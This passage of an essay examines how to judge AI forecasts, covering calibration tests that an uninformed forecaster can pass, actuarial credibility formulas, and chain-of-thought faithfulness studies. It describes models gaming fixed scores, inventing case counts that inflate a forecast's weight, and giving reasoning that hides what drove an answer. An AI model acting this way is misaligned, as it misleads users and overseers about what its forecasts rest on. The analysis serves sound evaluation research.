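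Repeating the running frequency works only while the rate is fairly stable. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, even one that an opponent designs to make the forecaster fail. If the opponent makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise, any forecaster who follows a predictable rule will be badly calibrated. Foster and Vohra's forecaster therefore picks some forecasts at random, and the opponent has to decide whether the event will happen before seeing the pick.

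A later, simpler version of the method allows only round forecasts, such as 0%, 10% and 20%. For each one, the forecaster keeps a tally of how many events happened after it, minus how many it implied. A positive tally means the forecast has been too low. A 0% forecast can never have been too high, nor a 100% forecast too low, so there is always either a forecast with a tally of zero or a pair of neighbours, such as 20% and 30%, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster uses a forecast with a zero tally if there is one. Otherwise, the forecaster picks one of the pair at random, favouring the one with the smaller error. If the tallies are +2 and −1, the forecaster says 20% a third of the time and 30% otherwise. The errors then tend to cancel whatever the opponent does, and the tallies grow much more slowly than the number of forecasts.

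Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer gave the name "defensive forecasting" to a family of methods that choose each forecast so that the whole record will look as if the events had been drawn with the stated probabilities. Recht (2026), in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, argues that these methods can satisfy both calibration checks and proper scoring rules without any model of the world, because the evaluator fixes the rules in advance.

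For proper scores, however, such methods can score about as well as the best rule in a set that the designer chose beforehand, but not necessarily as well as someone who knows more. The method's score will approach 0 if it keeps track of each project's place in the cycle of five, and will otherwise stay near 0.16. Recht's advice to collect as many variables as possible amounts to the same point.

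### Tests that an uninformed expert can pass

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that a large class of tests, including cleverer ones, has the same weakness. Each test in this class reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, using only the forecasts and the outcomes. Anyone who reports the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. But someone who knows nothing can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the outcomes turn out to be, by choosing forecasts at random in the right way.

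The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew how nature would generate the outcomes could report the true probabilities and pass 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about such games, the forecaster can guarantee the same chance of passing without that knowledge by choosing among strategies at random.

Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result in 2008 to tests with no fixed end date. In their setting, the expert starts by submitting a complete theory that gives a probability for every event after every possible history. They assume that any decision to reject the theory depends only on its predictions up to the date of rejection. They later constructed a test that drops this assumption and that a bluffer can't reliably pass. However, that test requires the complete theory, which a model that answers one question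 at a time never supplies.

These theorems show only that a passing strategy exists. Using it requires the expert to know the test in advance, and finding the right random mixture may take an impractical amount of computation. A chatbot is unlikely to be doing this when someone asks it about an election. The theorems matter more for systems that developers train against a fixed score, because such a system could learn to score well in ways that reveal little about what it knows.

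Comparing experts with each other works better than testing each alone. In 2008 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a simple test can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, provided that one of them does. In the same year Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed grouping events by a rival's forecast and checking each expert's calibration within each group. In the example of the building projects, the expert who always says 20% looks calibrated when tested alone. But the projects to which a rival gave 100% all finished on time, although the expert had given each of them 20%.

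This is a good defence of tournaments, which compare forecasters on the same questions. But it works only if a better-informed rival takes part, because forecasters who all repeat the running frequency will look equally good. Someone who has only one model's answer about a rail line has no rival forecast to compare it with.

### Errors that one score hides

The Brier score is one of many proper scores, which can rank the same forecasters differently. The Brier score gives little weight to errors about rare events. Someone who says 0.1% about events that happen 1% of the time loses only 0.000081 per question on average, the same as someone who says 50.9% about a coin toss. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test where half the questions are coin tosses and half are events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125.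 One who knows nothing about the rare events but does a little better than chance on the coin tosses scores about 0.1, and so looks more skilled.

Scores on yes/no questions also fail to show errors about how large a quantity will be. Suppose two models forecast the number of measles cases in a future week, and both give a 90% chance of more than 100. The first gives a 10% chance of more than 1,000 cases, and the second gives a 10% chance of more than 100,000. If 150 cases occur, both score 0.01 on the question "more than 100?". A proper score for the upper estimates of 1,000 and 100,000 penalizes each model by a tenth of its overshoot, which is 85 for the first and 9,985 for the second.

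Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found this pattern in real models. They used the continuous ranked probability score,

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where F(z) is the stated probability that the quantity will be at most z, y is the actual value, and the bracket is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. On long-range questions about a computer strategy game, more capable models tended to do worse by this score (a rank correlation of −0.42 between capability and accuracy). On matching yes/no questions, the Brier score showed them doing better (+0.45).

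The problem arose when growth accelerated before a crash. In simulated epidemics, more capable models extrapolated the growth more aggressively, and their upper estimates were far too high. When growth was linear before the crash, they did better than weaker models, as usual. The pattern also appeared in 1,339 seasons of measles data from American states and territories, but the Brier score did not show the decline in performance there.

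Telling models what they were forecasting improved their forecasts for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6's explanation mentioned that a currency reform could stop the inflation, but this had little effect on its middle estimate, which was about seven million times too high.

### How many forecasts it takes

Even with the right score, outcomes are slow to reveal an error in a probability. Suppose a model says 10% about many separate events that in fact happen 5% of the time. We want a test with at most a 5% chance of rejecting an accurate forecaster and an 80% chance of catching this one. With p₀ for the stated probability and p₁ for the true rate, the usual approximation for the number of forecasts is

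n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% test and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The numerator is 1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.218 = 0.677. Dividing by 0.05 gives 13.54, and squaring that gives 183.3, so we need 184 forecasts.

An exact calculation gives roughly the same result. If we reject the 10% estimate whenever 11 or fewer of the 184 events happen, we wrongly reject an accurate forecaster 3.8% of the time and correctly reject the inaccurate one 79% of the time.

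| Stated probability | True rate | Resolved forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 30% | 178 |
| 10% | 5% | 184 |
| 2% | 1% | 987 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 10,000 |

At one such forecast a week, 184 would take three and a half years. An AI system can answer hundreds of questions at once, so it can build up a record faster than a person. But the table assumes the events are independent. If a single recession delays all the projects, they give much less information than the same number of independent projects would.

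Small samples make overall scores unreliable too. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) covered 16 races and gave superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for the market. The Alaska race was still undecided. If it went the other way, the superforecasters' score would rise to 0.108, a larger change than the original gap between the two scores.

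A single surprise is weaker evidence still. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, within the year, and AI solved one. Alexander (2026) counts this as a failure in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Alexander also reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which is better evidence.

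Pooling forecasts on different subjects provides more cases, but it can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives a 22% chance to each of 100 rail lines opening on time and each of 100 court cases succeeding. If 10 of the lines open on time and 34 of the cases succeed, the total is 44 of 200, or exactly 22%. The model looks perfectly calibrated even though its estimates were too high for rail lines and too low for court cases. To notice this, an evaluator has to decide that rail lines and court cases belong in separate groups, which is the reference class problem again. Roth and Tolbert's group-by-group corrections also need far more cases than rail lines provide.

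### Forecasts that results cannot judge in time

Some forecasts resolve only after the decisions that depend on them. If a model gives a 22% chance that a proposed rail line will still be running in 2080, nobody can score that forecast before deciding whether to build the line.

Conditional forecasts may never resolve. If a city asks how likely the line is to open on time with double the budget, but then doesn't double it, there is no result to score. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement, but a good record on ordinary questions evidently doesn't guarantee a good one on conditional questions.

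Causal questions are even harder. If the city doubles the budget and the line opens on time, the line might have opened on time anyway, or the city may have spent more because the project was already going well. To measure the effect of the budget directly, we would have to run the same project twice. The institute is trying this in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. This lets them score causal forecasts about the game, but we don't know how far skill at forecasting the game carries over to rail lines.

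De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that people who act on forecasts need more than a number, because they also have to understand why an outcome is likely and what would change its chances. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and thinks that AI agents are close to top human performance, so the argument isn't a complaint about their accuracy. A city deciding whether to fund a rail line could check this week whether the 41 lines exist. It would have to wait years to learn whether its own line opens on time, and even then one outcome would be weak evidence of whether the 22% was right.

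## How actuaries weight a frequency by the data behind it

Insurers can't wait for results either, because they must set a price before they know what a customer will claim. Suppose a machine shop with 20 workers wants insurance against workplace accidents. Last year 4 of its workers, or 20%, had an accident, while the rate for all machine shops was 10%. The insurer may charge the shop for a run of bad luck if it relies only on the shop's own record, but relying only on the rate for all shops ignores evidence that this one is more dangerous than most.

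Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, usually take a weighted average of the two rates:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate

Z is the credibility weight, a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the insurer ignores the shop's record, and at 1 it ignores the class. Actuaries mainly want to know how much data is behind a frequency such as 4 of 20, and they express the answer as a value of Z.

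The machine shop example, though not its numbers, comes from Whitney's *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918). Whitney explained that only some kinds of insurance have this problem. People die once and fires are rare, so an insurer learns little from one customer's record and has to use the class rate. Many employers have accidents often enough for their own records to be useful evidence.

### How many claims a record needs

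An earlier paper, Mowbray's *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary to Give a Dependable Pure Premium?* (1914), considered when an insurer could rely on a record alone to estimate the pure premium, the part of the price that covers expected claims. Mowbray called a pure premium dependable if it had a high probability of being within some chosen distance of the true one.

The calculation is short. Suppose we expect λ claims. If claims are independent and each is unlikely, the actual number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which has a standard deviation of √λ. When λ is large, the actual number is within 1.645 standard deviations of λ about 90% of the time. We want that margin to be no more than a fraction r of λ:

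1.645 √λ ≤ rλ, so λ ≥ (1.645 / r)²

If r is 5%, this gives (1.645 / 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims. Longley-Cook (1962), in *An Introduction to Credibility Theory*, reports that actuaries often used this number as their standard for "full credibility". If a record had at least that many claims, Z was 1 and the insurer could set the rate from that record alone.

The standard depends on the number of claims, not the number of people. In one of Mowbray's examples, an insurer wants its estimate to be within 10% of the true rate with 90% probability. It needs 4,605 workers to estimate the rate of temporary disability, which affects 5.52% of workers a year, but 448,264 to estimate the rate of fatal accidents, which kill 0.06%. The two groups would produce similar numbers of claims, about 254 and 269. A base rate of "2 in 5,000" is therefore less reliable than the sample size might suggest, because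 it rests on only two events.

Most records have too few claims for full credibility. Actuaries usually gave these a partial weight with the square-root rule. We can derive it by requiring that luck in the record move the estimate no more than it would at full credibility. In a record with n claims, the standard deviation is a fraction 1/√n of the expected number, and multiplying the record by Z reduces its effect to Z/√n. Setting this equal to 1/√1,082 gives

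Z = √(n / 1,082)

A record with 100 claims gets a weight of 0.30. The machine shop has only 4 claims, so its weight is 0.06 and the estimate is 10.6%.

This method, called limited fluctuation, assumes that everyone in the record faces the same risk and that accidents are independent. It also ignores differences in claim size. Mowbray warned that it was unsuitable for industries such as coal mining, where one disaster can kill many people. A dependable rate could also become inaccurate if conditions changed.

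The choice of 5% and 90% is arbitrary. Longley-Cook's table of alternatives runs from 271 claims (within 10%, with 90% probability) to 10,623 (within 2.5%, with 99% probability). A record of 100 claims gets a weight of 0.61 under the first standard and 0.10 under the second. Longley-Cook accepted that the choice was arbitrary and thought the standard was useful mainly because it made actuaries treat different records consistently.

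A more serious objection is that the method ignores the quality of the estimate that gets the remaining weight. The machine shop's record gets a weight of 0.06 whether the 10% comes from a thousand similar shops or from somebody's guess. If the 10% is a guess, the insurer should give the 4 accidents more weight. Longley-Cook made a similar criticism about updating old rates. A type of business with few recent claims probably had few claims in the past too, so its old rate also has little data behind it, and the new data should get more weight than the square-root rule gives them.

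### Weighing a group against its class

In Whitney's approach, the weight given to a machine shop's own record depends on how much the shops differ in danger. If all shops were equally dangerous, any difference between their records would be due to luck, and the class rate would be the best estimate for every shop. If some shops are much more dangerous than others, a bad record is more likely to reflect a real difference and should get more weight.

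The modern version of this idea is named after the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann. In *Experience Rating and Credibility*, Bühlmann (1966) looked for the pricing rule with the smallest squared error across all of an insurer's customers and suggested approximating it with a linear formula. We can derive the weight by minimizing this error.

Let θ be the shop's true accident rate. Across all machine shops, θ has an average of m, which is the class rate, and a variance of a. Even in a shop with a known θ, luck affects which workers have accidents. Let v be the variance that luck produces for a single worker, averaged over the shops. If the rate in the shop's record is x, the error of the weighted average is

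Z(x − θ) + (1 − Z)(m − θ)

The first term is the luck in the shop's record, and the second is the real difference between the shop and its class. These are uncorrelated, so with n workers the expected squared error is

Z² v/n + (1 − Z)² a

This is smallest when Z v/n = (1 − Z) a, which gives

Z = n / (n + k), where k = v / a

So k is the variation due to luck divided by the real variation between shops. It is also the number of workers a shop needs for its own record to get half the weight. The more the shops differ, the smaller k is, and the more weight even a short record gets relative to the class rate.

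Suppose k is 60. With 20 workers, Z is 20/80, or 0.25, and the estimate is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 10% = 12.5%. Larger shops with the same accident rate get higher estimates.

| Shop's own record | Z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 12 of 60 | 0.50 | 15.0% |
| 40 of 200 | 0.77 | 17.7% |
| 400 of 2,000 | 0.97 | 19.7% |

The value of k depends on how much the shops differ from one another, not on how many cases are behind the class rate. Even if the 10% came from a million workers, k would still be 60 as long as the shops differed by the same amount. More data about the class would give the insurer a more precise average, but it wouldn't show how far above or below that average this shop is.

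Whitney had reached nearly the same formula in 1918, with expected claims in place of workers. The formula required a measure of how much employers in each class differed, but Whitney thought collecting those statistics for every class was impossible in practice. Whitney wrote that the constant in the formula "must be determined by judgment". Whitney's committee tried various general assumptions and kept those whose results looked sensible to experienced underwriters.

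### Prior knowledge measured in cases

Actuaries used such formulas for decades without fully explaining why they worked. Bailey (1950) admitted in *Credibility Procedures* that actuaries had gone beyond what they could prove and could show only that the procedures worked in practice. Statisticians objected because their textbooks treated each new set of data as if nothing were known beforehand. Bailey answered them by deriving the formula from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

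For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a worker has an accident, Bailey described the actuary's prior knowledge with a beta distribution. This is a family of curves over the possible rates from 0 to 1, with two parameters, α and β. The average rate under the curve is m = α / (α + β). If s of n workers then have accidents, Bayes' theorem changes the average to

(α + s) / (α + β + n)

The result is the same as if the actuary had already seen α accidents among α + β workers and simply added the new ones. It is also the same as Bühlmann's. For yes-or-no outcomes, v is m(1 − m) − a, and the variance of a beta distribution is a = m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1), so

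k = v / a = m(1 − m) / a − 1 = α + β

The prior knowledge therefore counts as much as data on k cases. In the example, a class rate of 10% with k = 60 counts as 6 accidents among 60 workers. Adding the shop's 4 accidents among 20 workers gives 10 among 80, or 12.5%, as before.

An insurer with records for many shops can estimate k from them. Suppose it has records for 100 machine shops with 20 workers each and an average accident rate of 10%. If all the shops were equally dangerous, luck alone would give their recorded rates a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 / 20 = 0.0045. If the recorded variance is 0.0059, the excess of 0.0014 suggests real differences between the shops. Multiplying this excess by 20/19 as a small correction gives a, the variance of the shops' true accident rates, as about 0.00147, which makes k about 60.

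With these numbers, the shops' true rates have a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, so that is the typical error from using the class rate for every shop. The typical error from using only each shop's own record is 6.7 points, and from using the weighted average it is 3.3 points.

These errors are averages over all the shops. If one shop's true rate is 20%, the formula will on average put it at 12.5%. Bailey, quoted by Longley-Cook, explains that insurers set thousands of rates, so they can accept biased individual estimates if the estimates are right in total and the errors are smaller overall.

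Using the shop's record alone can also give absurd results. If none of the 20 workers had an accident last year, the shop's own rate is 0%, and an insurer that believed it would charge nothing for claims. Bailey made this point about estimates that use the value that makes the data most probable. That value is zero for many customers, and Bailey called using it "suicidal" for an actuary. With k = 60, the estimate for this shop is 6 of 80, or 7.5%.

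Mayerson (1964), in *A Bayesian View of Credibility*, pointed out that actuaries had never asked how much confidence they had in their current rates. Mayerson calculated how many cases of data a 10% rate would be worth, depending on that confidence. The answer was 3,597 cases with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and 222 with a standard deviation of 2 points. (Bailey's formula gives two more both times, because Mayerson starts from a distribution in which all rates are equally likely, which is itself worth two cases.) An actuary would raise the estimate for the machine shop from 10% to only 10.1% with the first prior, and to 10.8% with the second.

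### Keynes on the weight of evidence

Mayerson's two actuaries give the same probability but have very different amounts of evidence for it. Keynes had already considered this difference in a chapter first published in 1921 and reprinted in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*. He explains that new evidence can raise or lower a probability but always increases its weight. If the machine shop has a year without accidents, for example, the estimate of its accident rate falls but the insurer knows more about the shop.

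A single percentage doesn't show how much data is behind it. An insurer might estimate a shop's accident rate at 10% after watching it for decades, or because it knows nothing except the class rate. The more data behind an estimate, the less new evidence changes it. Suppose one estimate of 10% has the weight of 60 cases and another has the weight of 6,000, and then 5 of the next 20 workers have accidents. The first estimate rises to 13.8% and the second to 10.05%.

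Keynes returned to the idea in *The General Theory*, warning against giving great weight to matters that are "very uncertain". He added in a footnote that this did not mean "very improbable", and referred readers to the chapter on weight (*Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments*, 1990). An estimate of 1% can rest on abundant data, as it does for some kinds of insurance claim, while there may be almost no data behind an estimate of 50%.

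Actuaries are more optimistic than Keynes about measuring weight. Keynes thought we can say which of two arguments has more weight only in a restricted class of cases. We can if one person has all the evidence another has and more, but it is unclear whether ten years of a shop's accident records outweigh a safety inspector's report. The actuaries' k allows some such comparisons because it converts general knowledge about a class into a number of cases. But insurers can calculate k only because they have records for many similar customers. Without those records, choosing a k for the inspector's report would be a judgement.

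Z also depends on what the data are used for. In Longley-Cook's example, fire records from Oregon might deserve a high weight when an insurer sets rates in Oregon and a lower one when it sets rates in Pennsylvania. The number of fires is the same in both cases, but the records are less relevant to Pennsylvania.

### What the professional standard requires

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Credibility Procedures* (2013), or Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25, has applied to this work in the United States since May 2014. Actuaries must follow it when, for example, they blend two sets of data or describe their data as statistically credible.

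The standard calls the machine shop's own record the subject experience. Relevant experience is other data, such as the accident rate for all machine shops, that the actuary judges to be predictive of the same quantity. It should resemble the subject experience in characteristics such as the people covered and how often claims occur. If it doesn't, and the actuary can't adjust it so that it does, the actuary should not use it.

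This rule matters because the choice of class can change the estimate more than the choice of formula. If the insurer kept k at 60 but compared the machine shop to all workplaces, and those had an accident rate of 4%, the estimate would be 8% instead of 12.5%. The reference class problem remains, and the standard leaves it to professional judgement.

Actuaries should also consider whether the subject experience is already part of the relevant experience. If the shop supplied much of the data behind the class rate, blending that rate with the shop's own would count its accidents twice. They should also consider whether recent data predict better than older data, and whether each set of data is homogeneous. If all 4 accidents happened to the shop's 5 welders, treating welders separately might improve the estimate, but it would leave only 5 workers in one group. Under the standard, actuaries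 should therefore balance homogeneity against the size of the data set.

The standard doesn't prescribe a formula, and an actuary may give a record full, partial or no weight without using a rigorous mathematical model. Actuaries should disclose their procedures, and any material changes to them, whenever they judge this appropriate, so someone reading an actuary's report might not find every number needed to recalculate Z. A separate standard on communication, No. 41, adds further disclosure rules, including one for actuaries who rely on other sources and disclaim responsibility for an important assumption that somebody else chose.

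The earlier version, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Credibility Procedures Applicable to Accident and Health, Group Term Life* (1996), covered fewer kinds of insurance. It also called for procedures that did not tend to bias the results materially. Some commenters on the draft objected to full credibility because they thought no data set was ever large enough. Bühlmann's formula is consistent with their view, since n / (n + k) never reaches 1.

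The 2013 version of No. 25 seems to be current. The Actuarial Standards Board's *ASB Annual Report 2025* lists seven standards that the board revised or considered revising that year, and No. 25 is not among them. Nine other standards were in development.

No. 25 has no rule about checking whether the claims in a record really happened. A separate standard, No. 23, covers data quality. Ordinarily, each accident in an insurer's record corresponds to a claim that somebody filed.

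### Using the formula on a model's base rate

A forecaster could use the same method for a rail line, treating the city's earlier lines as the subject experience and comparable lines elsewhere as the relevant experience. But n in the formula has to be the number of real cases. If a model invents that number, both the rate and the weight are wrong.

Suppose an insurer asks a model about the machine shop's accident record, and every answer puts the rate at about 20%. The class rate is 10% and k is 60.

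| What the model reports | What is behind it | Estimate if the insurer believes the count | Estimate from the real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 of 20" | The shop's accident log | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| "Perhaps a fifth" | A guess, with no count | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| "4 of 20" | Nothing | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| "40 of 200" | Nothing | 17.7% | 10.0% |
| "20 of 100" | The same 20 workers, found on five websites | 16.3% | 12.5% |

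The invented "40 of 200" moves the estimate three times as far as the invented "4 of 20", although both report the same rate and neither has any data behind it. The formula gives more weight to a larger denominator, even an invented one, and sets no limit on its size. An estimate openly labeled as a guess has no n, so a cautious insurer would give it no weight unless tests had shown how many real cases the model's memory should count as. The labeled guess therefore has less influence than an invented count.

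In the last row of the table, the model found real, not invented, data but counted them five times because five pages repeated the same figures. A model also double-counts if the class rate it recalls comes partly from cases it then finds in a search. Actuaries avoid this by knowing which customers are in each data set. To do the same, a model would have to identify its cases individually, not just report totals.

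Real cases can also provide less information when they share a cause. If one explosion caused all 4 accidents at the machine shop, the shop has had one event. Whitney's formula assumed that accidents were independent and excluded catastrophes. Suppose accidents to any two workers in the shop have a correlation of 0.1 because one explosion can hurt several people. The usual adjustment divides n by 1 + 0.1(n − 1), so 20 workers count as about 7 independent ones, and Z falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Rail lines that one agency built during the same recession would need a similar adjustment, but a reader can't tell from the phrase "41 comparable lines" whether those lines need it.

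The value of k is harder to find for rail lines than for machine shops. It depends on how much the true rates of different groups vary, which can't be estimated from a single list of 41 lines and its average rate. Someone would have to group the lines, perhaps by city, and check whether the groups' on-time rates differed by more than luck would explain. Most cities have built few lines, so the estimate would be imprecise. For many of the questions people ask models, such as whether a particular government will fall, it is not clear what the groups would be.

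Without such data, k has to come from judgement. Actuarial standards allow this, since Whitney's constant also came from judgement. Bühlmann defended using informed judgement about how much an insurer's customers differ, and argued that people make better decisions when they express their beliefs about uncertain matters than when they refuse to judge. A model's answer could reasonably give a guessed class rate of 10% and a weight of 60 cases for that guess. A reader who would give the guess a weight of only 10 cases could recalculate the machine shop's estimate as 16.7%.

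The same defence doesn't work for an invented n. A judgement about k is an opinion about how much machine shops differ, and other people can disagree with it, but "4 of 20" is a factual claim that 20 workers exist and 4 of them had accidents. An actuary who made up those workers would be falsifying the record, even if the resulting price were reasonable.

Even with real counts and a sensible k, the formula supports the 12.5% only if someone used it to calculate that figure.

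## Whether the stated base rate produced the probability

Suppose a model correctly cites the transport ministry's list of 41 lines but would have given the new line a 22% chance without it. The model would still give 22% if the ministry found a mistake and changed the count from 9 to 30. The list does not support this forecast, on the view that a base rate supports a forecast only if the model used it.

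Philosophers draw a similar distinction between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. A juror who has heard conclusive evidence against a defendant may vote to convict out of dislike for the defendant rather than because of the evidence.

An unused base rate, whether real or invented, is one that appears in the explanation but did not affect the final probability. Counting the cases again won't show that the rate was unused, so an overseer has to find out how the model arrived at its probability.

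### Testing a claim about cause and effect

The claim that the base rate produced the 22% is causal. It implies that the model would have given a different probability if the base rate had been different and everything else the same. The obvious test is to change the base rate and see whether the forecast changes.

Changing one thing in a prompt may not reveal a cause if something else would have had the same effect. Suppose the prompt contains both the ministry's list and a consultant's estimate of 22%. The model forecasts 50% with neither, and 22% with either or both. Deleting only the list leaves the forecast at 22%, so the list seems irrelevant, even though it would have lowered the forecast by 28 percentage points on its own.

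*Anchors in the Machine* (2025), which examines how arbitrary numbers in a prompt influence models, uses a measure from game theory that allows for this. The Banzhaf value averages the effect of adding one part of the prompt over every combination of the other parts:

β = (1/2^(m−1)) Σ [v(S with the list) − v(S)]

Here m is the number of parts, S runs over the combinations of the other parts, and v is the model's output. In the example, adding the list lowers the forecast by 28 points when the consultant's estimate is left out and does not change it when the estimate is included, so the list's value is −14 points.

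A base rate can also influence the answer without going through the written reasoning. Faithfulness is the degree to which that reasoning describes what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three requirements for it. The reasoning must determine the answer, the model must use the reasoning, and nothing in the prompt may affect the answer by a route that bypasses the reasoning. The text "9 of 41, so about 22%" meets the first requirement because a reader can work out the answer from it, but it fails the second if the model would have answered 22% whatever it had written.

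Researchers have several ways to test for this, and each can mislead.

| Test | Applied to the rail line | Sign that the base rate was unused | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove evidence | Delete the ministry's list from the prompt | The forecast stays at 22% | Another source had the same effect |
| Insert evidence | Add a false list with 32 of 41 lines on time | The forecast stays at 22% | The model recognized the list as false |
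| Force an answer | Demand a probability before any reasoning | The immediate answer is 22% | The model used the list without writing about it |
| Read activations | Track a signal inside the model as it reads the list | The signal doesn't change | The signal measures something else |

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that faithfulness has no gold-standard measure, because nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning to compare with the text. It recommends using several measures together.

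### Removing and inserting news articles

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Raphaël Sarfati, Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) applies all four tests to forecasting models. An AI research agent made by the interpretability company Goodfire ran the experiments, with human feedback. Most of the experiments used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters. A typical prompt contained several news articles and a question, such as which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. The model reasoned, gave an answer, and stated the probability that the answer was right.

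The removal test deleted one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. The researchers ran each prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities. They also measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed beyond its normal variation between runs of the same prompt. In 460 comparisons, the probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than between ordinary reruns, so someone comparing the explanations would have had little sign that the article mattered.

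Some of the 460 shifts may have been chance. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), two runs of an unchanged forecaster gave probabilities that differed by 6 points on average. That forecaster was a different model with its own search step, but with that much noise, we would need about 18 runs of each prompt, not 3, for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift on a single question. If a shift was only noise, we would expect the reasoning to stay the same. The measure of wording is also crude, since a model could change one decisive sentence and keep the rest.

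For the insertion test, Claude Sonnet wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions. On 81.2% of the questions, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it. On another 14.7%, it mentioned the article but did not adopt the evidence. It adopted the evidence without mentioning the article on only 12 questions, or 2.5%.

That is 2.9% of the questions on which the article swayed the model. The rate in the removal test was much higher, at 23%, but the two rates have different denominators and aren't directly comparable. Removal also leaves the model with nothing new to mention. The researchers counted a question as open if any of its three runs mentioned the article. Among individual runs that the article swayed, 3.8% didn't mention it.

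The insertion test also shows that faithful reasoning can rely on a false base rate. If a model were given a fake article in which 32 of 41 comparable lines had opened on time, it might raise its forecast and cite the article as the reason. Its explanation would be faithful because the base rate did produce the probability, even though the count was false.

Written reasoning that omits an influence isn't always unfaithful either. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that written reasoning compresses a large computation into a short text, so it has to leave things out. In their experiments with hints planted in prompts, models mentioned the hints much more often when allowed more tokens for reasoning, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Hints that the models didn't mention could still change the answer by changing the reasoning. Similarly,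 the ministry's list might lead a model to write more about construction delays, and so lower its forecast, without citing the list. *Thought Branches* (2025) looks for such effects by restarting the reasoning many times from different points and comparing the resulting answers.

### What the probes detected

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each word or piece of a word. The probes in this work combine the lists into a summary s and turn it into a probability:

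probe = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w · s + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b and leaves the forecasting model unchanged. Sarfati and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether the model's answer would be correct.

The best of these probes was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe.

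The researchers then checked whether a probe responded when they removed or inserted articles. Across all 1,792 cases, the probe's shifts correlated at 0.565 with shifts in the stated probability and matched their direction 83.6% of the time. In the removal test, changes in the written reasoning correlated at only 0.215 with those shifts. In the 107 silent removals, the probe still moved by 6.5 points on average and in the right direction 78.5% of the time.

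The paper overstates what the probes do by calling them "lie detectors". They estimate whether an answer is correct, so they can't show which fact in an article mattered or whether the model concealed anything. Removing an article also inevitably shifts the probe's output somewhat, because doing so changes the prompt, and the probe reads activations from the prompt as well as the reasoning. A shift in the right direction is therefore better evidence than a shift alone. To detect the use of a base rate, researchers would probably need a probe trained on something more specific, such as the frequency the model is using.

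### Answers given before any reasoning

The forced-answer test used a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters. The researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer immediately, then compared these answers with its normal ones. Its confidence was nearly the same either way, with a correlation of 0.90 across the test questions. The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the questions. On two less familiar sets of questions, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.78, and the answers matched 64% and 56% of the time.

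Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the test questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, the answer after reasoning was correct 4% of the time and was the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

If forecasts about rail lines work the same way, the model may have already settled on 22% before it wrote "9 of 41". But the forced-answer test only shows whether the model needed to write out its reasoning to reach its answer. If the ministry's list is in the prompt, the model could get 22% from it without writing any reasoning, and the forecast would still depend on the list. The test is more informative about a base rate that the model introduces in its own reasoning. An answer given before "9 of 41" can't depend on the written fraction, although the model might have recalled the figure without writing it.

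The study tested news articles, not base rates. Its percentages measure the model's confidence in an answer it had chosen, whereas the 22% is the probability of an event someone else specified. Both forecasters are also small by current standards.

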